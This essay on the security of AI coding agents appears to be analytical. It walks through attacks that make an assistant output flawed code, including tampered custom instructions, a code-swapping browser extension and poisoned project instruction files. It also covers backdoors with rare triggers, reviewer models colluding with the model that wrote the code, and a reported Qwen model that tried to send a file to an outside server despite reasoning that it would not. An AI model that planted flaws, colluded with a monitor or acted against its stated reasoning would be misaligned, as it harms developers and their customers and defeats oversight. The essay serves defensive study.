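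The second attack does not interfere with ChatGPT. The browser extension sends a copy of the user's prompt to the attacker's server, where a small open-weight model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, writes a vulnerable version of the program. The user sees ChatGPT's own answer, but when they press the "copy" button, the extension puts the attacker's version on the clipboard. Someone could read the answer in the browser line by line, find nothing wrong and still paste in the flaw. The attack failed when either model's answer contained two pieces of code in the same language, because the extension could not match up the two models' code and left the clean version in place.

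Ryu and colleagues tried to produce 13 classes of vulnerability from CWE, a standard catalogue, including weak encryption, passwords written into the program and database queries that let an outsider insert commands. They report that the attacks can produce all 13, but this somewhat overstates the attacker's contribution, because for at least three of the classes ChatGPT wrote vulnerable code in response to an innocent prompt, with no attack under way.

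For several other classes, a plain instruction was enough. ChatGPT resisted some direct instructions, such as one to write unsafe database queries, but the researchers got the same result indirectly. Sometimes it wrote the flaw but warned the user about it. The researchers could suppress some of these warnings, and they made others useless by having ChatGPT call the vulnerability by a nonsense name. They ran the reported tests in January 2025 on GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper appeared. Newer models may be better at refusing, but a model that follows its user's standing instructions more faithfully could also be easier to misuse this way.

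The researchers then tested whether people would catch the flaws. Each participant used ChatGPT to complete two Python tasks. One was to store website comments in a database and display the latest five, and the other was to encrypt and decrypt messages. The attack planted one vulnerability in each. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers examined their final code.

In the Custom Instructions group, 7 of 8 participants submitted code with both planted flaws, as did 10 of 13 in the browser-extension group. Only two people in the study reported anything odd. One noticed that the pasted text was wrong and submitted clean code, but blamed something an earlier participant had left on the clipboard. The other thought the ChatGPT website lacked a secure connection, and submitted the vulnerable code anyway.

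Those groups are very small. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 47% to almost 100% for the first group and from about 46% to 95% for the second, so the study doesn't show which attack is harder to notice. Most participants were graduate students with formal security training, who might do better than the average user, but they were also doing a study exercise with no customers to protect. No comparison group used an untampered ChatGPT, so some of the flaws might have appeared without an attack. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the programs were short and nearly everyone had the chance to read every line.

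Participants who said they had considered that ChatGPT's code might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws. However, Ryu and colleagues checked nine such factors and found a statistically significant link only for this one. With that many comparisons, one result of this strength could easily be chance.

The researchers' attacks would need changes to work on the payment company's agent, which edits files directly and has no "copy" button. They expect tools built into an editor to be more dangerous, though they did not test this, because such tools produce more code and give the developer fewer natural pauses to read it. They acknowledge that real projects have team review and automated tests, which their participants did not have.

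Better account security would stop much of the first attack. Ryu and colleagues recommend an email alert whenever someone changes the instructions, and a physical security key to approve the change. Neither would stop the second attack, because the browser extension never has to log in. A developer could defend against that attack by reviewing the code after pasting it into the editor.

### Instruction files and other text the agent reads

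Custom Instructions affect one person's account. Many software projects also keep shared instructions for coding agents in a text file stored with the code, such as which tests to run and which components to use. If someone slipped a bad instruction into the payment company's file, every developer's agent would receive it with the next task. The harness might also give the file to the model that reviews the change and the model that repairs it. An instruction that presented a weak balance check as company policy could then influence how the code is written, reviewed and repaired.

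*Beware EviLLM* is only indirect evidence for this, because its instructions came through an account setting and its participants worked alone. The company would also have an advantage over the ChatGPT users, because the file is part of the project and a change to it should go through a pull request, where colleagues can read the change and later see who made it. That works only if they review a change to plain English as carefully as a change to the refund code.

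An attacker can also use the settings stored in a project. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* describes three flaws in Claude Code, all of which Anthropic has since fixed. One could let a project's configuration run commands on the developer's machine. Another could send the agent's requests and the developer's API key (the secret code that identifies a paying customer) to an attacker's server. The developer only had to open the project, and the requests could go out before Claude Code asked whether the developer trusted it. The attacker could presumably also answer those requests, in which case the developer would unknowingly be using code from a different model.

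In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources to a release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding extension. Amazon said an error in the added code stopped it from running. If it had run, the model would have been following instructions from its own harness.

The attacker may not need access to any official instructions, because agents also read web pages, error reports and other people's code, where the attacker can hide instructions. This is known as *prompt injection*. Ryu and colleagues regard it as less dependable than their own attacks because the attacker has to write the text in advance and cannot be sure how the program will use it. In one example they cite, an instruction hidden in a job application can only make a screening tool answer "yes". Their objection applies less to a coding agent, which can run commands and edit many files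 after reading a single page unless its operator has limited what it may do.

Models occasionally recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it, without altering anything the agent reads. Ryu and colleagues point out that the research on this did not measure how often developers install such a package and ship it in their product.

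### Stealing from developers or changing their software

Most known attacks on coding tools have been attempts to steal from developers or get into their machines. In 2025 a developer who used Cursor lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the programming language Solidity, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The extension installed software that collected passwords and wallet data.

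Attackers also steal access to AI models. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents in October and early November 2026. In several of these incidents, the attackers wanted keys that would let them run models at someone else's expense. They used one stolen key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Wiz estimates that this case and one other cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

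An attacker can profit from this kind of theft within days. Tampering with the software a developer is writing takes much longer to benefit the attacker, because the flaw first has to survive review and reach customers. This slower attack would suit a patient attacker with a particular target, such as a government. The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is a precedent from before coding agents. Intruders hid a backdoor in a trusted software update that went to thousands of organisations.

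None of the real attacks described here is a confirmed case of a compromised AI tool planting a vulnerability in the software a developer was writing. *Beware EviLLM* did this, but only as an experiment. Such attacks could still be happening, because they are harder to notice than theft, whose victims eventually see the missing money or an enormous bill. A planted vulnerability may look like an ordinary mistake, and a developer who finds one will probably fix it without asking whether the editor extension put it there.

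Attackers can also use what they steal to change software. In the Cursor case, stolen credentials let the attacker alter a product that thousands of people trusted. If the remote login had worked more often, the attacker would have had access to many developers' machines and source code, and could often have submitted changes under the developers' names. At the payment company, an intruder with that access could edit the refund code without involving the model.

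## Telling planted vulnerabilities from ordinary mistakes

An attacker who controlled the payment company's model would not need to write anything that looks malicious. The code for partial refunds has to check that the person asking for a refund is logged in and that the order belongs to their shop. If the model leaves out the ownership check, refunds still work for every honest shop, and the tests pass unless one of them includes an attempt to refund another shop's order. But an attacker with an ordinary account could refund orders at any shop on the service. A weak default, such as a daily refund limit that stays off until someone switches it on, would be almost as useful to the attacker.

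Programmers and models often forget checks like this, and the code would look the same whether the flaw was planted or accidental. But attackers have to search for an accidental flaw, while someone who plants a flaw knows where it is from the day the code goes live.

### How often models make ordinary mistakes

Veracode's *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* found that models produced insecure code in 45% of its tasks. Each task asked a model to complete a short piece of code that had both a secure and an insecure solution. The instructions did not ask for security, and Veracode's own scanner marked the answers. The 45% is therefore a failure rate on problems where mistakes are likely, not an estimate of how much AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode sells software for finding security flaws, so it also has a commercial reason to draw attention to insecure code.

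The rate of vulnerable code depends heavily on the test. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) put it at 19% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, when the prompt contained nothing unusual. When gersonkroiz tried to repeat that work in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the same model's rate was 85% in one test. So a company can't look up a normal failure rate and treat anything above it as suspicious.

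A flaw is also weak evidence of tampering if clean models often produce it. Suppose one model in 10,000 is compromised and always leaves out the ownership check, while clean models leave it out 45% of the time, a figure borrowed from Veracode's overall rate. Finding the flaw then raises the chance that the model is compromised from one in 10,000 to about one in 4,500. If clean models made the mistake half as often, the chance would still be only about one in 2,250. If they made it only once in 10,000 programs, the chance would be about one in two. An attacker therefore has reason to choose a flaw that clean models often produce by accident.

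### The same app for different customers

It is hard to tell from a single flaw whether it was planted, so researchers compare large numbers of programs. If a model writes less secure code when the prompt names one customer than when it names another, ordinary mistakes don't fully explain the difference.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for other businesses. Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. It changed only the phrase in the model's standing instructions that said who the app was for. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as vulnerable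 if at least one attack worked.

Hirundo also retrained a copy of the model to remove what it regards as bias in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, then repeated the test. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, reports the results for both versions.

| Customers compared | What Hirundo counted | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Vulnerable apps | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
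| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customers | Apps that let any user read everyone's secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US defence contractor and neutral customers, with an instruction to write secure code | Vulnerable apps | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

The most important flaw was the one from the refund example. The apps checked that a user was logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. Semgrep, a conventional scanner, almost never detected this flaw with the rules Hirundo chose. It flagged 2 of 1,840 apps, although the attacks had broken into 1,144.

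One advantage of this test is that it counts an app as vulnerable only if somebody actually broke into it. But it covers one model and one task. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Hirundo picked that task because it had shown the clearest gap of the 11 tasks in a small trial. The result is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap would be on ordinary work. Hirundo also counted apps that would have failed BaxBench's full check of whether they worked, because the model wrote too few that passed.

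### How many programs a comparison needs

A comparison like Hirundo's has to be large enough to separate a real gap from luck. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real gap four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. If the two vulnerability rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of programs needed for each customer is approximately

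n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate. For 59% and 70%, the formula gives 293, and a slightly more exact version gives 296. For 59% and 60%, it gives about 38,000. Because the gap is squared, a gap one-tenth as large needs about a hundred times as many programs. Catching an attacker who made only one extra program in a hundred vulnerable would therefore require testing a very large number of programs.

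Hirundo had 190 apps for each contractor, enough to find a real gap of 11 points statistically significant only about 61% of the time. The gap it reported was significant, and the published percentages imply a p-value of about 0.02. If the customer's name made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 2% of such tests. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 20.6 points, so the true gap could be very small or nearly twice the reported one. Tests that often miss real gaps also tend to exaggerate the ones they find, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

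The number of comparisons Hirundo could have made also matters. The three in the table use different pairs of customers and count different things. Four types of customer make six pairs, so two ways of counting give 12 possible comparisons, and the security instruction adds two more. These 14 comparisons would produce 0.7 false alarms on average. Three gaps from separate sets of apps, all in the direction Hirundo expected, are harder to explain as luck, but I would still give them less weight than three comparisons announced in advance.

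### CrowdStrike and Booz Allen's earlier tests

Two earlier reports made similar claims about Chinese models. CrowdStrike, which sells security products, some of them for AI systems, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks, paired each with 121 descriptions of the customer, and tried every combination five times. It ran the model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek may add to its own app. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of answers with severe vulnerabilities rose from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

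With 250 answers per description, the Tibet result has a p-value of about 0.03 if the answers are treated as independent, and 120 comparisons with the baseline would produce about six p-values below 0.05 by chance. CrowdStrike does report significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Worse code across many descriptions that mention the same group would be much stronger evidence than the Tibet figure, but CrowdStrike does not publish the rate for each description. It used another language model to judge the answers. On 85 answers that a person also scored, that model was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time.

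The attempted replication by gersonkroiz found no noticeable difference between two of the political triggers and a control. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because the main attempt had only 100 answers for each trigger, and detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% requires about 410. In the test where 85% of the code was already vulnerable, the rate had little room to rise. A further test used 282 samples and a scanner that looks for known patterns in code, which could easily fail to detect a missing ownership check. The researcher warns that CrowdStrike omitted details of its method and that the replication team had no background in security.

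In May 2026, Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government and sells AI evaluation services, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best-known result in its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), is that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, rose by much less, one by 5% and the other by 20%. The score of the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, so a model's country of origin was a poor guide to how secure its code was.

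The main report refers to more than 2,800 trials, and Booz Allen's technical appendix counts 3,389 runs, but only 1,016 of those runs received a vulnerability score because models refused many of the requests. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight results. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, and the appendix rightly says that each combination needs enough runs to average out the variation. However, it does not report the number of runs for each combination, or any variances or confidence intervals. With 15 programs for each customer, a test could reliably detect an increase in the share of vulnerable programs from 45% only if the share rose to about 88% or higher.

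Refusals are another problem, because the answers that remain may not be a fair sample. The appendix is also inconsistent about how often models refused. It states that every Chinese model refused all the politically sensitive requests about China, but its chart puts DeepSeek's average refusal rate at 8%. Qwen3-Coder's 130% increase is large enough to justify properly repeating the experiment, but the published data do not show how much of it could be due to chance.

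Booz Allen says it did not see models inserting backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Luria nevertheless describes both earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors. Booz Allen recommends that the US government ban Chinese models from government and critical-infrastructure work, which goes well beyond its evidence on intent. A ban could still make sense if the models write worse code for those customers by accident, but banning Kimi would need another justification, because it did not write worse code for them.

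### Triggers that nobody tests

All three companies chose prompts they had reason to suspect. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. But an attacker could use a trigger unrelated to politics, such as a file name, a date or the name of one customer's internal project. Mada's altered models, for example, added their extra line only when repairing code from a particular open-source project.

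If the trigger never appears in the test, a larger sample does not help, because a backdoored model and a clean one would give the same results. A backdoor is also hard to detect if its trigger appears only occasionally. Suppose a model normally writes vulnerable code 59% of the time and always does so when the trigger is present, which happens in one prompt in 1,000. The overall rate rises by only 0.041 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 23 million programs from the suspect model and as many from a clean copy, if the tester had one.

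Even rare behavior can be easier to find if it stands out. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, reported that another Qwen model had tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing while writing a rule for detecting malicious downloads. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At exactly that rate, a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A single attempt was enough for Cohere to notice because an unexpected connection to Beijing is obvious in a log, whereas a planted missing ownership check would be hard to pick out among hundreds of accidental ones.

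### What could explain the gaps

Luck is the easiest explanation to test, because another team could choose the comparisons in advance and generate several hundred new programs for each customer. SecurityLab mentions an independent check that cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports finding no third-party replication by 1 November.

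The wording of the prompt could also produce a real gap without any hostility to the customer. "US defence contractor" may lead a model to write a longer or more complicated program, which has more places for mistakes. Booz Allen compared a US government agency with no named customer at all, so its result could be due to the word "government" as much as to the country. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors is better, but it cannot show whether the US contractor got unusually bad code or the Chinese contractor got unusually good code. Adding French, Indian and Brazilian contractors would help settle that, as would describing each customer in many different ways. Hirundo's retrained model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation.

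CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the flaws are a side effect of training. It thinks DeepSeek probably trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that the model learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Careless code for those groups would then be an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow subject changes behaviour on unrelated ones. CrowdStrike's examples fit this explanation fairly well. One program for a bank in Tibet was not even valid code, and a saboteur would presumably want the customer to use the program. An app for a Uyghur community did run, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in.

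Hirundo's retraining offers some support for this explanation, because the company says it used no programming tasks or descriptions of the customers. If correcting political answers also removes the gap in the code, the two probably have a common cause. But the evidence that it removed the gap is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between the contractors fell by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. The change for the Hong Kong group is clearer. The retrained model also wrote safer apps for neutral customers, so the retraining affected more than the model's politics. Hirundo could test whether any retraining has this effect by retraining another copy for the same length of time on an unrelated subject.

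Luria argues that the experiment proves the weakness is in the weights. That is reasonable, since Hirundo ran the model itself, but sabotage and an accident would both leave it there. Alibaba could investigate further by testing copies saved at different stages of training. A gap that first appeared after political training would point to a side effect, while training examples that paired American customers with insecure code would be strong evidence of intent. A witness or messages between staff could also provide such evidence, but outsiders have none of these sources.

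A model's written reasoning may not show whether it planted a flaw deliberately. Booz Allen found that MiniMax cited a rule against military work while considering an air-defence request, then wrote the code anyway, with more flaws than usual. This suggests that the rule was connected to the flaws, but not that anyone intended them. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what a model will do. In Cohere's test, the Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools, then tried to upload the file, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*.

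Outside researchers suggested an innocent explanation for the upload. Alibaba may have trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, so the model learned to do the same elsewhere. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that follow-up research also points to an accident. In this case, the researchers could trace a specific address and command to behavior the model probably learned in training. A missing ownership check leaves much less to trace because the flaw is an absence of code.

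On present evidence, the flaws found in these studies seem more likely to be a side effect of training or wording than sabotage, partly because they are so common and the code is sometimes too poor to use. But a careful attacker could train a model to fail in the same untidy way. The customer ends up with a weak app whatever the cause, as Luria points out, but the payment company's response would need to depend on the cause. If the missing check was an accident, the company could repair the refund code and look for similar mistakes. If somebody had planted it, the company would also have to distrust everything else the model had written and every review in which it had found nothing wrong.

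## Why a model is a weak check on its own code

A model's approval of its own code is weaker evidence that the code is sound than it seems, even if nobody has tampered with the model. The model can overlook a flaw because it still lacks knowledge it lacked when it wrote the code, because it favours code that resembles its own, or because the conversation that produced the code influences its judgement. The evidence for favouritism as a cause is weak, and a company can do more about the conversation's influence than about the missing knowledge.

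### The same misunderstanding twice

Suppose the model left out the ownership check because it thought any logged-in shop was allowed to refund any order. It would then write a test in which a logged-in shop refunds an order, and the test would pass. A reviewer that read the request the same way would approve both the code and the test.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how an agent that misunderstands what the customer wanted can write a program and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't share the misunderstanding, which it can pick up by reading the first agent's code or explanations. Even without reading them, an agent that runs on the same model may have the same misunderstanding because it learned from the same data, though the paper leaves open how often this happens.

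*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 71 of about 250 failed engineering simulation submissions (28.5%), the program and the calculations meant to check it shared the same untested assumption or error. In one case, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected results. Its own tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. The count includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often self-checking worked.

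*Coding Triangle* (2025) compared how models' solutions scored on tests the models wrote and on the correct tests. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected answers, its solutions scored up to 40% higher on its own tests. When the expected answers came from correct solutions instead, the gap was at most 5%. This suggests that wrong expected answers caused much of the gap, although the models' tests also tended to leave out unusual inputs.

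*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but concedes that a model family may fail to flag the vulnerabilities it tends to write.

### A preference for familiar code

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other output that is just as good. Researchers first studied it in prose, and it looks much weaker in code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed each model two short Python programs, one of them its own, and asked which was better without saying who wrote them. A third model judged the same programs for comparison.

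Researchers tested four pairs of models and found one clear case of a model favouring its own code. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own program to DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of comparisons, while a neutral judge preferred Claude's in 63.4%. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed comments and type labels and gave the variables generic names. Claude Haiku also tended to choose the better-documented program when neither was its own, so it seems to have favoured documentation more than its own work.

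The programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and most of the judges were small or fast models, so a stronger model might show more self-preference. But this would probably matter less for the payment company's reviewer, which accepts or rejects a single pull request without comparing it to a rival version.

### The conversation that produced the code

There is better evidence that a model goes easier on code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write patches for real software projects and then rate them. A model rated the same patch either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a new one that presented the patch as a user's submission.

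In one study, a model rated patches that passed the project's tests and patches that failed. When it rated them in a new conversation, a passing patch scored higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. In one test with insecure patches, models were five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as their own earlier work.

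Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. More reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce the bias. Starting a new conversation largely avoided it and takes little effort. But a company could easily miss the need for this if it tested its reviewer on stored patches by other authors. The bias would mostly be absent from those tests, so the reviewer would look better than it was in daily use.

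A new conversation helps less when the model writes tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and asked the models to write tests that would expose the faults. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written from the task description alone, by a model that had not seen the code, caught 25%.

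The researchers also showed the code to the model in a new conversation. This reduced detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with giving it only the description. Keeping the whole conversation reduced detection by 8 to 18 points, so most of the harm came from seeing the code, probably because the models took what the program did as a guide to what it should do. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same tendency. When models saw buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

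The payment company could therefore have one agent write tests from the refund request before another agent writes the code, but it should not expect too much from this. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, models that had not seen the code still missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately kept the harder ones.

### What self-review does catch

A model's review of its own code is still often better than no review. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that certain vulnerabilities in model-written code were real. They then asked the model that had written each flawed program to review its security. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable.

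The models could evidently recognise most of these flaws, yet still produced them when writing code. In a related test, asking for secure code at the start helped much less, reducing the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review step can therefore be worthwhile even when the same model does it.

But the 78.7% may overstate how well the models recognize insecure code. Every program in the review test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%. The models also knew they were looking for security flaws, and many of the flaws were of well-known types. Blain and Noiseux used an analysis tool from a company they founded.

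Other results are mixed. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), 64% of programs were secure when the model's criticism of its own code named particular lines or changes, compared with 56% when it gave only general advice. The specific criticism may have caused the difference, or the models may have been more specific on tasks they were better at. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) asked models to predict likely vulnerabilities before writing code. Some models then wrote safer code, but several showed little change or did slightly worse.

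*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well ten of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge finished code. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. All ten models had written some of this code, so each reviewer also judged its own work. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

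That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect ratings that Khullar and colleagues obtained in new conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of mistakes in the code. Khullar and colleagues' patches came from a single attempt, so some of the bad ones may have been obviously bad. Cuadron and Gupta's wrong implementations came from agents that could run their own tests and had declared the work finished, so the agents had already fixed many of the obvious mistakes. The payment company's pull requests are more like Cuadron and Gupta's implementations, because its agent also tests the code before submitting it.

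Models are better at repairing mistakes than at noticing them. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 requests in a row on the same software project. On their own, the agents completed an average of 51% of these sequences. The average rose to 59% when, after each failed request, the agents were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to make a repair. That message came from tests the agents could not see or change. A company loses this independent check if it relies on the same model to judge whether its code works.

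### Correct code that reviewers reject

A reviewer can catch more flaws simply by objecting more often. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if correct and buggy versions of more than 700 small programs met their requirements. On one set of beginner-level tasks, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when it had to answer only yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones. It therefore rejected about 14 more correct programs for each additional bug it caught.

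The models in that study usually gave a reason for rejecting correct code. In 48% of the explanations, the main objection was a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A developer would have to investigate such objections, because they sound the same as those in a useful review.

Jin and Chen used older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The other seven, from Anthropic and two Chinese developers, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Choosing a stricter reviewer would mostly have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

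Suppose the payment company receives 1,000 pull requests and 50 contain a serious flaw. A strict reviewer that rejects 60% of the flawed ones and half of the other 950 would raise 30 correct alarms and 475 false ones. Only about one alarm in 17 would be real, and developers would soon learn to ignore them.

False alarms do less harm if an agent handles them. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repair attempts left the code passing its tests. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the share of completed sequences by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of an outside check. Cuadron and Gupta did not measure how false alarms affect people's attention.

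### The chance that two checks both miss

The payment company's model reviews each change and also scans the whole program, so it has two chances to catch a flaw. The second check adds less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. The two checks have *correlated errors* when they miss the same flaws more often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose each check misses a given flaw with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is r. At r = 0 the misses are unrelated, and at r = 1 the two checks always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss is

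m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that both checks would miss a flaw if they were unrelated. The second is the extra risk from their tendency to miss the same flaws. If each check misses 30% of flaws, the results are as follows.

| Correlation (r) | Flaws that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.68 | 23% | 22% |
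| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The middle value comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They measured how often runs of the same model made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.68. At that level, ten copies carry only as much information as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.5.

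Begin and colleagues measured the 0.68 correlation on general-knowledge questions, not code, using four small open-weight models. Each question had one true and one false answer and came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the models may have agreed on wrong answers more often than usual. The correlation also varied from 0.59 to 0.83 between models. The 23% therefore shows how much correlation can matter, but it isn't an estimate for the payment company's reviewer.

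The 30% miss rate may also underestimate how often the model misses flaws in its own code. A company would usually measure the rate on a standard collection of flaws, but the flaws in the model's own code are ones it has already failed to avoid. If the same gaps in knowledge affect its reviews, it will miss more than 30% of them, even before accounting for correlation between the two checks.

### Planted flaws are different

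These figures all describe honest errors, in which the reviewer would have reported the flaw if it had recognised it. A backdoored model may recognise the attacker's flaw and pass it anyway, so for that flaw m is close to 1. At m = 1 the formula gives 100% for any r, so a second review by the same model adds nothing.

The reviewer's record on ordinary flaws would not reveal that it always passes a particular planted flaw. If it misses 3,000 of 10,000 ordinary flaws, adding the planted one to the test raises its measured miss rate from 30% to 30.007%.

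Measures that reduce honest errors don't address a backdoor. Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the old one, but the backdoor remains because it is in the model's weights. Removing comments and style from the code might prevent one copy of the model from signalling to another, but a reviewer trained to ignore a particular missing check would do so even without a signal.

For the attack to work, the reviewer must either see the trigger or recognise the planted flaw without it and let it through. A file name or a customer's name in the code would work as a trigger, because both the writer and the reviewer would see it. If the trigger appeared only in the developer's original request, and the reviewer saw only the code, the reviewer might catch the flaw as often as it normally would.

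This is mostly inference, because the backdoor experiments did not test review. The closest evidence concerns models trained to recognise another model's code. Barkhordar and Thapa cite Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), who found that a monitor trained this way could still collude with the model that wrote the code, even after the researchers removed the comments. Without that training, monitors were poor at recognising the other model's code.

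Barkhordar and Thapa's results help explain why training matters. After they removed the obvious differences in style, the models they tested could no longer reliably tell GPT-5's programs from others, but a simple classifier trained for the task still got 93% to 96% right. The code still contained distinguishing patterns, and an attacker who could train the reviewer could teach it to use them.

Khullar and colleagues point out that ordinary models with no hidden aim also review their own work leniently, so a lenient review is not evidence of a plot. If the payment company discovered that its model had approved code without the ownership check, the approval alone would be very weak evidence that anyone had tampered with the model.

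## When the same model audits and repairs existing software

People wrote much of the payment company's code before it started using a coding agent, so a model that audits this code is less likely to share the author's blind spots than when it reviews its own work. But the company's developers may not have read the code for years, and they rely on the audit to find its flaws. If the same model writes the repair, they also rely on it to fix the flaw correctly.

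### From a suspected flaw to a patch

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software (code that anyone may read, use and change) for flaws and repairing them without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the systems, which mostly followed the same steps.

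A system first looks for places where the program might go wrong. It can feed the program huge numbers of odd inputs (*fuzzing*) or have a model read the code and suggest where to look. It then confirms a suspected bug by finding an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. At the payment company, this proof might be a script that sends two refund requests at the same moment and gets both paid.

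The model then works out the cause and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the proof no longer works and runs the project's existing tests. If any of this fails, the model tries again; otherwise, the system submits the patch. Anyone can confirm the flaw by rerunning the proof, without having to trust the model, but it is harder to confirm that the patch is good.

Commercial systems work in a similar way. Google's Big Sleep looks for unknown flaws, and its CodeMender repairs them. According to Popa and Flynn's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), a second model compares the old and new code, and Google's researchers review every patch before sending it to a project. OpenAI sells Codex Security, which tries to confirm each flaw in an isolated copy of the program and proposes a patch for the customer to review. Anthropic unveiled Claude Code Security a few weeks before Codex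 Security was released, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security*, and by May 2026 it was offering business customers a tool called Claude Security.

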